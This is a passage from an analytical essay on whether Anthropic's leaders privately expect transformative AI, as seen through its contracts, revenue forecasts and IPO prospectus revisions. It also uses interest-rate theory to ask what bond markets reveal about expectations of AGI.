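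Someone could make these bets without expecting AGI. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year. Even if the whole $900.9 billion fell due within ten years, Anthropic would owe an average of $90 billion a year, a third more than its current revenue. It has other costs too, so it needs its sales to grow, but a company that expected AI to remain a very popular office tool could have signed the same contracts.

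Rivalry can make a company spend heavily to guard against an outcome it thinks unlikely. Suppose a firm worth $2 trillion sees a 10% chance that AI will ruin it unless it owns some of the technology. It can sensibly pay up to $200 billion for protection. Amazon and Google both sell their own AI, but each also holds a stake in Anthropic that protects it if Anthropic wins. Each stake is worth more than $100 billion, though the companies paid far less.

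Money was also easy to raise. Anthropic raised about $105 billion in November, including $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of these companies sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, so some of their investment will come back to them as sales, whether or not they believe in AGI.

Anthropic's sale of new shares, equal to about 7% of the company, could even be a sign that it doubts AI will change rapidly. The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf pointed out in 1984 that managers are reluctant to sell new shares if they think the market undervalues the company. But Anthropic needed the money for computers, and a company that expects the AI race to be over in a few years can't wait for a better price.

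A voluntary delay is harder to dismiss as a sign of belief. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused general releases of new frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic accepted a real competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution. Altman also cited safety when he said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, but Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that volatile markets were leading other companies to postpone their listings too.

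### Seventy billion dollars and the world economy

In March 2025 Anthropic publicly forecast that it would build powerful AI, the equivalent of Nobel Prize winners, in late 2026 or early 2027. That November, The Information reported that the company expected revenue of as much as $70 billion in 2028, a year or more after it expected to have that AI. This is about 0.06% of world output in 2025, which was $118 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI's leaked forecast of April 2025, $174 billion in 2030, is about 0.15% of the same output.

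Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If Anthropic's customers gained ten dollars for every dollar they paid, revenue of $70 billion would mean $700 billion in benefits, or 0.6% of world output. For the benefits to equal 10% of world output at the same ratio, the company would need revenue of about $1.2 trillion.

A sceptic can fairly object that these are forecasts for a very successful software company, and that people who expected something like the industrial revolution by 2028 should have forecast more. The private figures are modest and the public ones are bold, as the exaggeration view predicts.

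However, revenue is a poor measure of how much a technology changes. If several companies could supply AI that did a lawyer's work for little more than the cost of electricity, competition would keep the price low while the legal profession changed completely. Finance staff also tend to give investors figures they are confident of reaching. Anthropic's proved far too cautious, as by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was already running at almost the rate it had forecast for 2028. In December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) described the company as on course to break even in two years. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

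The leaked forecast is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders privately expected little. Faster sales don't show that AGI is near either, since $68 billion a year is only 0.06% of world output.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus describes a company's business and risks to people who may buy its shares. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, on 1 June 2026. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a draft that leaked in September. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it twice, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI also filed a confidential draft in June but had not published a prospectus by 26 October.

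Anthropic forecast transformative AI in a public document, writing that it believes AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater effect than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors or the internet. It also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's total economic impact through 2031 would be $22.5 trillion, and said this was probably too low. Spread evenly over six years, IDC's figure comes to about 3% of world output a year, which is large but not on the scale of the industrial revolution.

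The company also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that its models might pass on flaws to the models they help build, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and make them safe.

Anthropic had more reason to be careful in this document than in an interview. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus, or an omission that makes it misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Investors misled by an executive in an interview generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable for the prospectus unless they show that they checked its contents with reasonable care.

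Writing "we believe" in a prospectus only partly protects a company from lawsuits. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable for stating an opinion there that it doesn't sincerely hold. The law that shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. If Anthropic's leaders privately thought AI would have little effect, they took a legal risk by writing that it would transform every sector. The risk may have been small, because courts often dismiss vague optimism as sales talk.

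The law does less to expose a company that privately expects faster AI change than it says publicly. Companies generally have no duty to publish internal projections, so if Anthropic privately put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 70%, it could lawfully keep that estimate to itself, as long as the omission didn't make its published statements misleading.

### Reading past the boilerplate

Companies get into trouble for leaving risks out but rarely for listing too many. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. A warning that something "may" happen also gives no probability.

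Changes between drafts of a prospectus can reveal more. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that companies often revise a draft because SEC staff asked for clarification, but that some revisions reflect new events or the managers' own choices. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, compares three versions of Anthropic's paragraph on how fast its research is accelerating.

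| Version | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold in its safety policy. |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time. It "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected from future models. |

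In the first change, Anthropic admitted something it had previously described only as possible. American courts have let shareholders sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had happened, as Facebook's shareholders did over the misuse of users' data. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to insist on the change.

With the last change, Anthropic disclosed a conclusion it had drawn from its own forecasts. Its policy sets the threshold at two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and even faster progress likely to follow. Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting such a pace as well as by observing one. In an assessment published the day before the change, it said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself. That is compatible with the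 later disclosure, which is about the company's future rather than a single model.

Investors thus learned that Anthropic expected its research to run at twice the normal pace or more, but not which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may have made the disclosure because of legal liability, or in response to findings METR had published five days earlier.

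### The prospectus beside Amodei's essays

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the prospectus, mentioning extinction only briefly and trying to sound like a normal company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the prospectus as warning of job disruption like that caused by earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". This is much vaguer than Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment.

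The contrast is sharpest on self-improvement. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own rule is a 14-day wait, except for safety work. A company can pursue automation and still want people involved, but Anthropic seems more reluctant in the essay than in the prospectus.

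Mowshowitz also understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But the founders acknowledged in their letter to investors that developing AI safely might require slower progress, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. He announced the six-week delay 11 days later. The company therefore sounded least worried when addressing investors. But it published all these statements, so they show a difference in emphasis between audiences rather than a hidden belief.

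### What interest rates measure

Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently expected a lot of growth, but someone could buy at that price because she expected sales to rise tenfold, without thinking about AGI. Share prices are also a poor measure of fear because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

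Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that interest rates are a better guide, because both hope and fear should raise them. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer lenders more. In symbols:

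*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. *ρ* is impatience, which includes the yearly risk of extinction. *θ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If *θ* is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an additional dollar half as much.

With *ρ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. The table applies the same values to a 30-year loan.

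| What lenders expect | Real rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---:|
| Growth of 2% throughout | 3% |
| Growth of 10% throughout | 11% |
| Growth of 2% for ten years, then 10% | 8.3% |
| Growth of 2%, with a 5% risk of extinction every year | 8% |
| A one-in-five chance of 10% growth throughout, otherwise 2% | 3.7% |

A promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today at an interest rate of 3% and 4 cents at 11%. With a one-in-five chance of the higher rate, it is still worth about 34 cents, which implies a surprisingly low rate of 3.7%. Lenders care most about being repaid in the futures where they haven't become rich, so those futures affect the price most.

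Through 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded between 2% and 3% a year. Yields were rising in October 2026, but they can't have been near 8% after inflation, because Anthropic's much riskier junior debt yielded only about 8.5% before inflation. Bond investors as a group therefore did not confidently expect explosive growth or extinction. They may still have given rapid growth a one-in-five chance. That would have added 0.7 points to yields, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy.

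In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked instead for sudden movements in US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the logic of the formula, investors expected less growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, after the releases than before.

### Would insiders move the price?

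If insiders knew that rapid change was coming, they could profit by borrowing at low long-term rates or betting against long-term bonds, and their trades should push rates up. But they may not have enough money to move rates. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If each of them bet $5 million against US government bonds, the total would be $26.5 billion, less than 0.1% of a market of roughly $30 trillion. They could borrow to bet more, but then a temporary fall in rates might ruin them before rates rose.

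Investors betting on AGI would also need other investors to change their minds in time. If the others aren't convinced until AGI arrives, the bet pays off only when the person who made it is already rich or dead. Someone sure of either outcome might prefer to spend the money now.

Trading restrictions limit what insiders' shareholdings show about their beliefs. Anthropic's co-founders agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year after the listing, so the fact that they still hold them shows little about what they believe. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Securities law also restricts trading on important information that isn't public, and an employer may forbid other bets.

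People who have left AI companies are freer to act on their forecasts. After OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund based on his expectations about AGI, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. His case shows that some insiders act on their forecasts, though he had already published his. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can infer what insiders think from bond prices only if there are many such investors or a few very large ones.

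A finance ministry that secretly expected AI to push real interest rates to 8% within ten years would borrow as much as possible now for 30 years. In mid-2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it made little sense for the Treasury to sell more long-term debt at the yields of the time. If he privately expected AI to raise those yields sharply, he was passing up a chance to lock in lower borrowing costs.
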